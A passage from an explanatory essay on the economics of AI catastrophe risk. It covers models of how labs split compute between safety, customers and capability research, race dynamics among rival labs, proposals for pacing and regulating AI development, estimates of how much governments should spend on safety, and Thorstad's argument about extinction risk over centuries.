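Extra safety compute speeds up learning less than proportionally. Gan assumes that half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, because a lab learns from studying the models it already runs. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of the lab's compute. Doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent makes learning about a fifth faster, and giving safety all the compute makes learning 2.7 times as fast.

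### Taking compute from customers early

Gan then asks how much a regulator could increase safety by making customers give up some services. In the main example, customers can lose up to 11.5 percent of the value they would have received during takeoff, equivalent to about two months of average service. If the lab keeps its split of compute constant over time, this frees enough compute to raise safety from 5 to 14.8 percent of the total without slowing capability research. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 58 percent.

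Spending the same budget early lowers the probability to 51 percent. The best schedule Gan found starts by putting more than a third of compute into safety and steadily reduces that share to 5 percent by the time capability is halfway up the scale, in about month 15. If the probability at full speed is 25 percent, the same approach lowers it to 14 percent.

The policy removes just under half of the cumulative hazard in both cases, but the gain is 24 percentage points in the first and 11 in the second. With a background risk of 20 percent and a future worth 100 units, as in the basic formula, those gains are worth about 19 and 9 units. The starting risk therefore heavily affects the policy's value, but not the best way to carry it out.

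Knowledge gained early is worth more in this model because it protects against everything that comes afterwards. The value of pausing for one more month, measured in cumulative hazard, is

knowledge gained × hazard still ahead − state hazard during the month.

At the start this is 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. The first models are fairly safe, so waiting adds little risk, and three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. By month 16 the result is negative, because the current model is already dangerous and there is little hazard left to reduce. Customers also lose less if they give up compute early, when the lab has fewer chips and its models are less useful.

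### Learning first and developing afterwards

Under the most cautious policy Gan examines, the lab puts all its compute into safety for a year and then resumes development. Compute doubles every six months in the model, so by then the lab has four times as much. It reaches each new level of capability exactly a year late, but development takes 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50, which leaves 87.5 percent for safety.

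This leaves a 2 percent probability of catastrophe at Gan's rate of learning, or 8 percent if safety research is only 69 percent as productive. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. A milder version spends 7.5 months on safety alone, then gives 40 percent of compute to safety and 39 percent to customers. Customers lose about 4 percent of their five-year value, and the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent at Gan's rate of learning.

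Gan does not model revenue. A real lab that served no customers for 30 months would probably run out of money, and its knowledge would then protect only whoever took over its work. The milder version is therefore a better guide to what a lab could do, although even in that version the lab stops serving customers for more than seven months.

### When capability research should pay

The lab could also take the extra compute from capability research. Under the rule that gives safety a constant 14.8 percent, each percentage point taken from research delays the end of takeoff by about three days. A point taken from research removes 25 percent more hazard than one taken from customers, because knowledge has longer to build up before each new model. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research releases when takeoff ends.

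If customers could use all of that released compute at once, taking compute from them would remove 0.084 of cumulative hazard per unit of lost service, compared with 0.062 for taking it from research. The compute should then come from customers. If they could use none of it, the figure for research would rise to 0.111, and research should give up compute too. The two sources are equally good if customers end up with 63.5 percent of compute after takeoff.

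With a small budget, this choice matters less than timing. Allowing cuts to research improves on the best early schedule that takes compute only from customers by at most 0.9 percentage points. But once customers have given up about 30 percent of their services, each further cut hurts them so much that taking compute from research does less harm, however much compute customers could use later.

Research is also the better source of safety compute in every case if it starts with more than 64 percent of the lab's compute, because a lab with that much in research loses little speed by giving up a percentage point. Gan reports that, according to Anthropic's stock market filing, at least 73 percent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes that a lab like this should fund safety by slowing its capability work.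 But the 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so research's share could be below 64 percent. Gan also cites an estimate that puts research's share at OpenAI at about half in 2025. At that share, the better source again depends on how much compute customers could use.

The answer is just as sensitive to how customers value extra service. Gan assumes that quadrupling the service doubles its value. If the value rises only with the fourth root of service, the safety compute should come from capability research in every case. Short-run evidence on demand for AI models suggests that the value may rise even more slowly. Gan's main example, which takes the compute from customer service, is therefore probably too favourable to capability research.

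### Where the 8.3 percent comes from

Nobody has measured how much hazard safety research removes, as Gan acknowledges. The AI Futures Project guessed that the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan assumes that a one-year pause at the start of takeoff, with safety research continuing at its usual share, would lower the probability by the same amount. He then solves for the rate of learning that gives 40 percent. At that rate, the pause multiplies the later hazard of 1.386 by 0.356 and adds 0.018 of hazard during the pause, for a total of 0.511.

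This probably overstates how much safety research helps. The AI Futures Project expects its system to work partly by making companies withdraw misaligned models, monitor their AI more closely and choose safer designs that cost more to run. Companies could do much of that without a year of new discoveries. If the starting risk were still 75 percent but the true rate were half of Gan's, the same pause would leave a 57 percent probability of catastrophe. At a tenth of Gan's rate, the probability would be 72 percent.

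The starting risk is a guess as well. The AI Futures Project says it is highly uncertain about how fast takeoff will be and how hard alignment is. Gan notes that Samotsvety Forecasting put the probability of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100 at 25 percent, and that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent. If the starting risk is 10 percent, early safety compute paid for by customers lowers it to about 5 percent.

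Gan also assumes that whatever a lab learns from today's AI models protects equally well against much stronger ones. He tests this assumption with a one-year pause that moves research compute into safety. If half of the knowledge fades over the takeoff period and safety research triples in productivity as AI models improve, the best time for the pause moves from the start to month 9. Waiting until then leaves a 27 percent probability of catastrophe instead of 30 percent. Either change alone hardly affects the best time.

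The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late, when going too fast is most dangerous and smarter AI systems can help with alignment. Its case is stronger than Gan's test suggests. Gan assumes that, for the same compute, capability research becomes ten times as fast by the end of takeoff, while safety research never improves more than threefold. AI that can speed up capability research tenfold would probably improve safety research more than threefold. But if the danger comes sooner than expected, a lab that has postponed its safety work will not have done it in time. A reasonable compromise is to start early on methods that are likely to carry over to stronger models and postpone work that depends on a particular model's design.

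The largest assumption is that the danger ends with the takeoff period, perhaps because superhuman AI that is under control can help align its successors. This is the time of perils hypothesis with a perilous period of only 18 months. If the danger instead continues, the probability of catastrophe under the constant-share policy is above 99 percent. Safety compute may still delay a catastrophe in that case, but the 51 percent figure would no longer mean that nearly half of all futures turn out well.

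### Safety work that makes AI more capable

Some safety research also helps a lab build stronger models. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes the model a better product and research assistant. The lab may then reach dangerous levels of capability sooner, with less time to learn before then.

Gan compares 13 versions of how safety research might work and asks what happens if a regulator has to fix the compute shares without knowing which version is true. In the ten versions where safety work does not advance capabilities, the probability of catastrophe is at most 0.3 percentage points higher than if the regulator knew. In the other three, the gap can reach 5.9 points at the main budget. Finding out whether safety work speeds up capabilities would therefore be more useful than measuring exactly how productive it is.

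The AI Futures Project thinks that regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, because most projects will mix the two. It suggests requiring companies to spend perhaps 25 percent of their compute on safety research and to publish all the results and nearly all the code. A company that used this compute for capability work would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But companies might avoid running safety experiments on their best models, for fear of revealing how those models work.

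### Rivals as background risk

These results all assume a single lab. If three identical labs each contribute a third of the cumulative hazard of 1.386 and one of them halves its share, the total falls by only a sixth, to 1.155, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 68.5 percent. The same discovery by a lab with no rivals would have lowered the probability by 25 percentage points instead of 6.5. The reduction is smaller here because the other two labs pose a background risk of 60 percent.

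Publishing the discovery could turn this background risk into target risk. If both rivals adopted it and it worked equally well on their models, the gain would return to 25 points, nearly four times as much. A safety investor should therefore consider carefully whether a lab shares its results.

A third paper, Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), lets rival labs choose how fast to go. A catastrophe at any lab destroys them all, but a lab that arrives early has a better chance of winning a large commercial prize. Each lab will accept another month of delay only if the delay reduces hazard (at the rate that would apply if every lab slowed down) by at least

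N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate. In the last term, which reflects the prize, π is the prize's share of the industry's total value and κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning it. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the threshold is 0.75 percent plus 7.5 percent, or about 8.3 percent a month. If a common rule slowed every lab equally, no lab would lose ground to another, and the threshold would equal the discount rate of 0.25 percent.

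| Arrangement | Share of compute in capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab slows to 0.06%, rivals adjust | 35% at the two rivals | not given | 57% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months is an assumption, because Gan chose κ to make labs race at exactly that speed. The comparison between arrangements is more informative. One lab that slows almost to a stop achieves only about a quarter of what the same restraint would achieve if it applied to every lab. With a starting probability of 25 percent, the unlimited common rule lowers the risk to about 4 percent, so the gain from coordination is 21 percentage points instead of 69.

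Competition also reduces the benefit of safety research. If the research became 25 percent more productive and labs kept their old speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. In the model, labs speed up because a month of delay now reduces their risk by less, so the probability falls only to 66 percent. Speeding up cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the safety gain in the cases Gan tests. An investor who assumes that a racing lab's speed is fixed will therefore overestimate the value of its safety work.

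Gan builds on earlier race models. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman showed in 2016 how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. Bueno de Mesquita and others found in 2026 that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed. In Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 model of two firms, low risk sustains a perpetual race and high risk rules one out, which fits with Gan's finding that labs speed up when development becomes safer. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms in their model to keep to a slower pace. For lesser harms such as toxic output, Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that competition can increase safety spending by the firms that use a model, although its supplier may spend too little.

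In Gan's model, if every lab published each capability finding immediately, none could get ahead, so all would slow to the pace of the common rule without any regulation. This is unlikely in practice because companies keep some research private and publish the rest late. Open publication would also help foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out.

### Amodei's proposals for pacing

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in September that the whole industry should advance capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He wrote that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the chance that something goes seriously wrong (quoted in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, The Indian Express).

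Gan's method gives a 40 percent probability of catastrophe after a one-year pause at the start of takeoff and about 18 percent after a two-year pause. This is weak support for Amodei, because Gan chose the rate of learning to produce the 40 percent. A second year might also be impossible to get, since the AI Futures Project estimates that China would catch up in about a year if American companies stopped. Amodei wants democratic governments to seek an international agreement and to restrict China's access to advanced chips, which could make a longer pause possible.

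In November, Amodei added principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), they include mandatory risk assessments, government power to block unsafe models, independent evaluators inside each company, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor. At Gan's rate of learning, a single pause of that length for every lab at the start of takeoff would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to between 66 and 69 percent. The effect could be larger if the wait applied to each new generation of models.

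Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Modeled as one lab's pause at the start of takeoff while two rivals carry on as before, the delay would lower the probability by little more than one percentage point. It may still be worthwhile as an example to others, but rivals in the model have no reason to copy it. Gan finds that a voluntary promise to go slowly would not hold, since each company could gain by breaking it.

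The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September, has the same weakness. It commits them to internal controls and outside audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan estimates that even if the audits led every lab to put 25 percent of its compute into safety, the probability of catastrophe would be 54 percent if the labs raced. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it would be 4 percent.

 

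In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race and questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Gan's results support this doubt about self-regulation even if every chief executive is sincere, because the incentive to speed up remains. Representative Greg Casar wants to go further and ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Amodei rejects a ban or a full pause as infeasible and undesirable.

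The AI Futures Project proposes binding limits that the American government could impose on its own. The government could temporarily halt improvements to the most advanced models, or require companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute for outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research. It could also bar companies from using models less than nine months old for AI research. The group's preferred system would cap each company's risk of existential catastrophe, at roughly 1 percent a month in its example.

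A monthly cap limits the total risk only if development ends on time. Three companies that each run a 1 percent monthly risk for 18 months have a cumulative hazard of 0.54, which gives a 42 percent probability of catastrophe. If the cap slows them down and takeoff lasts 30 months, the same monthly risk gives a 59 percent probability. To keep the total at 40 percent over 30 months, the regulator would have to lower the average to about 0.6 percent a month for each company.

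## National spending on AI risk: Jones's estimate

A government can pay for safety work that no company would fund, because the whole population shares the benefit. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones concludes that the United States could justify spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations count for nothing. One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion (Gilson 2026).

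In short, Jones's argument starts with the $10 million that American agencies typically use as the value of preventing one death. Removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth 1 percent of that, or $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $86,000). If the danger lies somewhere in the next 20 years, each person could pay $5,000 a year to remove it, or nearly 6 percent of GDP.

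Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. But $100,000 is the most a person should pay to remove the whole risk, and the right budget also depends on how much of the risk the money can remove.

### The value of a statistical life

The $10 million is what economists call the value of a statistical life, not the price of any particular person's life. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die.

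Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes two ways to estimate the value of a statistical life. Researchers can ask people what they would pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, or they can observe what people pay for bicycle helmets and airbags and how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

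These figures come from small risks and small payments. Someone who has already given up a fifth of their income will be less willing to give up another $1,000. A calculation about very large budgets has to account for this, as Jones's full model does.

### How the model chooses a budget

In the model, a typical American divides income y between consumption c and safety spending x, and chooses x to maximise

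u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y.

Here u(c) is the well-being that consumption brings now, δ(x) is the probability of extinction if people spend x, and V is the well-being they can expect from the rest of their lives if they survive. The factor β reduces V by 1 percent for each year of delay. People face this risk once, at the end of a period that lasts ten years in the main case.

The budget is right when another dollar would do equal good in either use. Jones rearranges this condition as

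s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v.

The share of income spent on safety is s. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption, is v. Americans each consume about $56,000 a year, so a remaining life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. If η is 0.01 and the risk is 1 percent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

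Effectiveness changes as spending grows, so Jones also needs a function that links the two:

δ(x) = δ₀ × [1 − φ + φ × e^(−αx)].

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the largest share of that risk that spending can remove, and α sets how quickly spending removes that share. The main case assumes a 1 percent risk, of which spending can remove at most half. Spending an entire year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction, lowering the risk from 1 to 0.75 percent. The table shows how the results change with these assumptions.

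| Case | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Danger strikes after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
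| Danger strikes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Modest concern for future people | 29.5% | 0.56% |

More effective spending can lower the optimal budget, because less money is then needed to achieve most of the possible reduction in risk. "Modest concern" means counting one future generation, the same size as today's population, and valuing each new life at twice the remaining life of an average American.

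Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from between 0 and 2 percent and varying the other main inputs just as widely. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1 percent. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent. With modest concern for future people, the average rose to 18.4 percent, and the best share was zero in only 15 percent of simulations. Each simulation finds the best share for someone who knows the true inputs, but a government has to choose without knowing them, so the average is not a recommended budget.

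These results come from the March 2025 draft, and Jones's August slides repeat the main ones. Jones treats consumption and GDP as equal, although consumption is only about two-thirds of US GDP. Dividing $10 million by GDP per person instead gives about 116 years, which lowers the best share in the main case from 15.8 percent to about 11 percent.

### When the best budget is zero

A third of the simulations recommend spending nothing, because even the first dollar does less good there than it would if people consumed it. Jones's approximate test for this is

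ξ × T × WTP < 1,

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years before the danger strikes, and WTP is people's willingness to pay to remove all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP.

In the main case, a 40-year-old with 40 years left will have only 30 left when the risk arrives, so $10 million becomes $7.5 million. After discounting, that is about 120 years of consumption. One percent of that is 1.2 years, and spending can remove half of the risk, so willingness to pay is 0.60 of a year's GDP. The test value is 0.5 × 10 × 0.60 = 3, well above 1.

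If the risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the test value would be 0.3 and the best budget would be zero. Smaller reductions in both the risk and the effectiveness of spending have the same effect when combined. If the risk is 0.5 percent and spending is as effective as in the main case, the best budget is 8.3 percent of GDP. If the risk is 1 percent and spending is less effective (ξ = 0.2), it is 7.2 percent. But if the risk is 0.5 percent and ξ is 0.2, the test value is 0.2 × 10 × 0.30 = 0.6, and the best budget is zero.

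Jones mentions that other dangers could also lower willingness to pay, as in the theory of competing causes of death, and that β could include them. The calculation leaves them out because they are probably small. If other causes had a 20 percent chance of killing people before the payoff, willingness to pay would fall from 0.60 to 0.48 of a year's GDP, and the test value would fall from 3 to 2.4, still above 1. In the full model, the best share would fall from 15.8 to about 13.4 percent. Under the approximate test, the best budget would fall to zero only if the risk from other causes exceeded two-thirds.

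A background risk of 20 percent in ten years is very high. Ord, whose estimates Shulman and Thornley use, puts the risk over a century at 5 percent for nuclear war and 3 percent for engineered pandemics, or about 0.8 percent per decade combined. Adding ordinary deaths to the background risk would count nearly all of them twice, because subtracting ten years from a 40-year life expectancy already allows for them.

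Timing could matter more than these other dangers. In the model, AI can't cause a catastrophe until all ten years of spending are complete. If one happened after five years, half of the money would come too late.

### Ten years of spending charged as one

The model's large budgets conflict with the short version of the argument. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP comes to about $13,600 per person each year, or $136,000 over ten years. This lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life, or about a quarter of the cost.

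The conflict arises because the model's risk reduction reflects ten years of spending, but its cost includes only one year's sacrifice. Spending a year's GDP, about $86,000 per person, lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000. Even the first dollars, which do the most good, return only about 40 cents each. If people bear the cost in all ten years, T drops out of the test, and the test's value in the main case falls from 3 to 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.3. The best budget is then zero, with or without the 20 percent background risk.

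Charging for all ten years lowers the best share as much as making the risk ten times smaller. Jones's 15.8 percent is therefore the best share for a risk of 10 percent, and the 8.3 percent is the best share for a risk of 5 percent. The survey of AI researchers that Jones cites found median risks of 5 and 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. But those answers were not limited to the next ten years, and they include a permanent loss of human power as well as extinction.

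This does not mean that the United States should spend nothing on a 1 percent risk. The zero depends on the assumption that a year's GDP, about $31 trillion, would remove only a quarter of the risk, and that the first billion dollars would do hardly more good than the thousandth. Research usually has diminishing returns, so the first billions should achieve much more. A function with that property is

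risk = 1% × (yearly spending / $1 billion)^(−0.074),

which removes 5 percent of the remaining risk each time spending doubles. The student's calculator of what a safety researcher's work is worth made a similar assumption about research. With Jones's allowances for age and delay and 340 million Americans, the best budget is then about $120 billion a year for ten years, or 0.4 percent of GDP. It lowers the risk to about 0.7 percent, nearly as far as Jones's main case does, for about a fortieth of the money.

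| Assumption | Best yearly budget |
|---|---|
| Each doubling removes 5% of a 1% risk | $120 billion |
| The same, with a 20% background risk | $97 billion |
| Each doubling removes 1% of a 1% risk | $32 billion |
| Each doubling removes 5% of a 0.1% risk | $14 billion |

Nobody knows whether safety spending would keep working at this rate through seven doublings. But the result is close to a more modest figure that Jones often gives. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) still considers $100 billion a year, a third of 1 percent of GDP, easy to justify. That claim is much more plausible than the 15.8 percent estimate.

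### Shulman and Thornley's case for governments

Shulman and Thornley work from a list of projects a government could fund, including vaccines, monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect the whole programme to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people.

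Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so cutting its probability by 0.1 percentage points saves about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest official value, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7 percent a year for ten years lowers this to $646 billion, which is still more than the cost. The authors consider 0.5 percentage points a better estimate of the reduction. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

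About 80 percent of the life-years saved would go to Americans alive today, so the cautious estimate for them alone is $517 billion. A further 20 percent chance that something else cancelled the payoff would lower this to $414 billion, barely above the cost. But the programme covers nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI, so it targets much of this background risk and would reduce some of it.

The 0.1-point figure is a judgement. The authors defend it by asking whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000 possible versions of the coming decade. On their cautious figures, the programme breaks even at 0.062 points, so its effect could be more than a third smaller than they assume without the programme losing money.

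They also argue that governments should use this test instead of giving enormous weight to future generations. Voters would reject a government that cut pensions and medical care to achieve tiny reductions in extinction risk. Even with modest concern for future people, Jones's estimate is 29.5 percent of GDP, which few democracies could spend on one danger in peacetime. The ordinary test already justifies spending much more than governments do now.

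Only about $10 billion of the $400 billion, or $1 billion a year, is for AI safety and governance. Jones's more modest figure is a hundred times as large, partly because Shulman and Thornley add up the costs of particular projects, while Jones starts from what safety would be worth and does not specify how to spend the money.

### Current spending and what more money could buy

Jones guessed in a September 2025 talk that the world spends maybe a billion dollars a year on AI safety (transcribed in the San Francisco Fed's *Chad Jones*, 2025). That would be about 0.003 percent of American GDP, and he bases his claim of a hundredfold underinvestment on this figure. Spending has probably risen since, because AI companies have grown quickly and OpenAI has added people to safety work. Even $5 billion would be a twentieth of what Jones recommends. Government grants have been much smaller. Shulman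 and Thornley cite $20 million from the US National Science Foundation in 2023 as a promising step.

A hundredfold increase could not go mainly to researchers. Dividing $100 billion among the roughly 600 people who worked in technical AI safety in September 2025 would give each $167 million a year. A sudden increase would raise salaries and fund weaker projects long before it produced a hundred times as much research. It might also pay for work that makes AI more capable.

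Jones said "Clearly, I don't know" about what the money could buy, but suggested more computing power for safety research and a shift towards narrow AI systems for medicine, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins. Computing power could absorb large sums quickly. Jones also proposed a tax on AI chips that would multiply their price, with the revenue going to safety research. The tax would slow development as well as raise money, so it could reduce risk even if the research budget were partly wasted.

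A government that accepts the argument for $100 billion should therefore increase spending over several years, unless it can usefully spend that much at once. But a gradual increase would do less good if advanced AI arrives soon. In that case, paying companies to take more time, or limiting how fast they develop new models, might be a better use of society's willingness to pay than a larger research budget.

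### Economists' objections

Judith Chevalier, in *Existential AI risk* (2025), agrees that society should invest significantly more in reducing AI risk but doubts that people value preventing extinction as highly as Jones assumes. She points to U.S. spending on asteroid protection, generously estimated at $3 billion for work that lowered the chance of an impact devastating the country by about 0.0012 percentage points over ten years. That works out to about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's model.

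This comparison is weaker than it looks because spending can understate what people are willing to pay. A person who buys a $20 smoke alarm may have been willing to pay $200 for it, and a country that finds a cheap way to deflect asteroids doesn't need to spend more just because lives are valuable. Chevalier assumes that further spending would have worked equally well, and accepts that the implied value would otherwise be higher. Chevalier also suggests that spending may be low because the public finds tiny probabilities hard to judge. Only 9 percent of Americans in a 2023 survey thought that NASA should not work on asteroid defence.

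Extinction may not be exactly as bad as the sum of everyone's deaths, and the difference could raise or lower the estimate. Someone who cares about future generations will think extinction is much worse. Jones needs only the narrower claim that people now alive want to avoid dying, whatever the cause.

Protection from AI would benefit every country, so each government is tempted to leave the cost to others. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion project that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. The project would cost the United States more than the $646 billion it is worth to Americans, but a group of countries could share the cost and all gain. Chevalier warns that if America restricts its own AI development, poorer countries might take greater risks to gain an economic advantage. If American spending could affect only half of the removable risk, willingness to pay in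 Jones's model would fall from 60% to 30% of a year's GDP.

Jones replies that a contest between the United States and China would resemble the nuclear standoff, in which both sides had reason to negotiate. The two countries could tax AI chips and let outside experts inspect their laboratories. This is a reason to seek an agreement, but governments should not budget as if one will succeed. Chevalier notes that countries have cooperated on asteroids, whereas cooperation on AI has barely begun and is controversial.

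Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York writes in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* that the comparison with Covid-19 also has limits. The pandemic was visibly killing people, and the costs of responding were fairly clear, while the danger from AI is more speculative. Lashkari adds that survey wording and respondents' biases may distort expert estimates of the risk. Jones can reply that the case does not depend on the survey's 5 percent, since a risk of 0.1 percent still justifies spending $14 billion a year in the illustration with diminishing returns.

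Lashkari's most important objection is that safety spending and AI development are hard to separate, since most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how fast companies build AI. The main drawback of safety measures may then be the benefits that people give up by waiting, which do not appear in any safety budget. Lashkari also points out that a government will learn more about the danger over time, so a fixed ten-year budget may be the wrong plan. A government could start with the projects most likely to work and expand the programme as evidence arrives, provided it does not wait for certainty about a danger that may occur only once.

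### How much risk to accept

In calculating the budget, Jones assumes that somebody will develop advanced AI. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask whether a planner acting for humanity should allow it. They compare futures in which AI takes over the main decisions in the economy, from one of vast wealth to several in which humans die out at once or later. Unlike the people in Growiec and Prettner's *The Paradox of Doom*, this planner can spend money to lower the risk. The planner would spend a great deal to do so, and might prefer not to develop the technology if some risk of extinction remained.

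How much risk the planner should accept depends on how much good extra wealth can do. In Jones's 2025 model, $10 million spread over 40 years makes each year of life worth about 4.5 years of today's consumption. The model's utility function has an upper limit, so even unlimited wealth could raise that value only to 5.5. If wealth were the only benefit, the planner should never accept more than an 18 percent risk of extinction to gain more of it, since 0.82 × 5.5 is about 4.5. If well-being can rise without limit, a large enough fortune can outweigh almost any risk. Growiec and Prettner find that this assumption can reverse their conclusion about developing the technology, but that the planner would still pay a large amount for safety.

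Jones had found the same sensitivity in an earlier study of AI that raises economic growth from 2 to 10 percent a year but might kill everyone. People should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction under a common utility function that has no upper limit, but only about a 2 percent chance under the function used in the 2025 model, partly because they would grow richer without AI anyway. Jones took the one-in-three result as a sign that the unlimited function did not describe his own preferences.

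The acceptable risk rises again if AI also cures diseases. Even people who gain little from extra wealth should accept a 25 percent risk of extinction if AI would halve their yearly risk of dying from other causes. People who care only about their own survival should compare their total risk of death with and without AI. Anyone who also values future generations should accept a much lower risk of extinction, because extinction, unlike cancer, would end humanity.

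None of these figures justifies accepting a risk that money or time could remove. In his 2026 essay, Jones argues that the benefits of AI may arrive more slowly than its dangers. Large economic gains require AI to take over nearly every task in a long chain of work, but a criminal could do great harm by using it to break into one virology laboratory. If he is right, delaying AI by a few years for safety work would give up less than the forecasts of rapid growth suggest.

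## Reducing extinction risk for one century: Thorstad's argument

Jones's estimates mainly count people alive today. Many advocates of work on existential risk also count the future lives that extinction would prevent, perhaps over millions of years. On this view, even a tiny reduction in the risk could have an astronomical expected value. They often add that the risk is high. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median of 19 percent for human extinction by then.

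The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), and again in *High risk, low reward*, that the two claims conflict, even though they seem to support each other. If every century is as dangerous as this one, rescuing humanity now does not save it for long. Thorstad argues this while accepting expected value reasoning and giving future lives full weight, so the dispute is about how long humanity is likely to survive.

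### The Simple Model

Thorstad starts from a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century of human existence is worth the same amount, v, if humanity survives it. Each century also carries the same extinction risk, r, and nothing of value follows extinction. The expected value of the future, including this century, is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

The future is worth 4v if r is 20 percent and 999v if r is 0.1 percent. A risk of 20 percent a century is equivalent to a yearly risk of 0.22 percent, which is well below the Green Book's catastrophe allowance but still reduces the value of an endless future to that of four centuries.

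Suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f of itself and does nothing about later risks. It raises the chance of surviving the century by f × r. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for all the later ones, which adds up to v/r. The project is therefore worth

f × r × v/r = fv.

The value of cutting this century's extinction risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. Cutting it by a tenth is worth a tenth of the value of one century (0.1v), whether the risk falls from 20 to 18 percent or from 2 to 1.8 percent. At the higher risk, the project is ten times as likely to prevent extinction, but the future it saves is a tenth as long on average because later centuries are also ten times as risky.

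Pessimism about risk lowers the value of an absolute reduction more. Such a reduction is worth fv/r, with f in percentage points, so a one-point reduction is worth 0.5v if the risk is 2 percent a century and only 0.05v if it is 20 percent. The basic formula did not have this effect because V was fixed. Here V shrinks as r rises, since the same r applies to every later century.

### How later danger limits the value of safety now

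If a project removes all of this century's risk and r is 20 percent, the value of the future rises from 4v to 5v. Humanity is certain to enjoy this century, but it starts the next one facing the same 20 percent risk, with a future again worth 4v. The project therefore adds only v, the value of one century. The gain is the same if r is 0.1 percent, because the value rises from 999v to 1,000v.

Extinction risk in this century is the target risk, and extinction risk in later centuries is background risk, even if AI causes both. The Simple Model uses one number for both. If this century's risk is p and the risk in each later century is r, cutting p by a fraction f is worth f × p × v/r. With p at 20 percent and r at 2 percent, a 10 percent cut is worth 1v. If the two risks are swapped, the same cut is worth 0.01v. Pessimism about this century therefore raises the estimated value of safety work,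 while pessimism about later centuries lowers it. These effects cancel exactly in the Simple Model only because it sets the two risks equal.

The limit of one century rules out some extreme claims. Thorstad considers a project that cuts this century's risk by a trillionth. A century with 8 billion people contains 800 billion years of life, so the project is worth less than one year of one person's life. Lifting several people out of poverty may well do more good.

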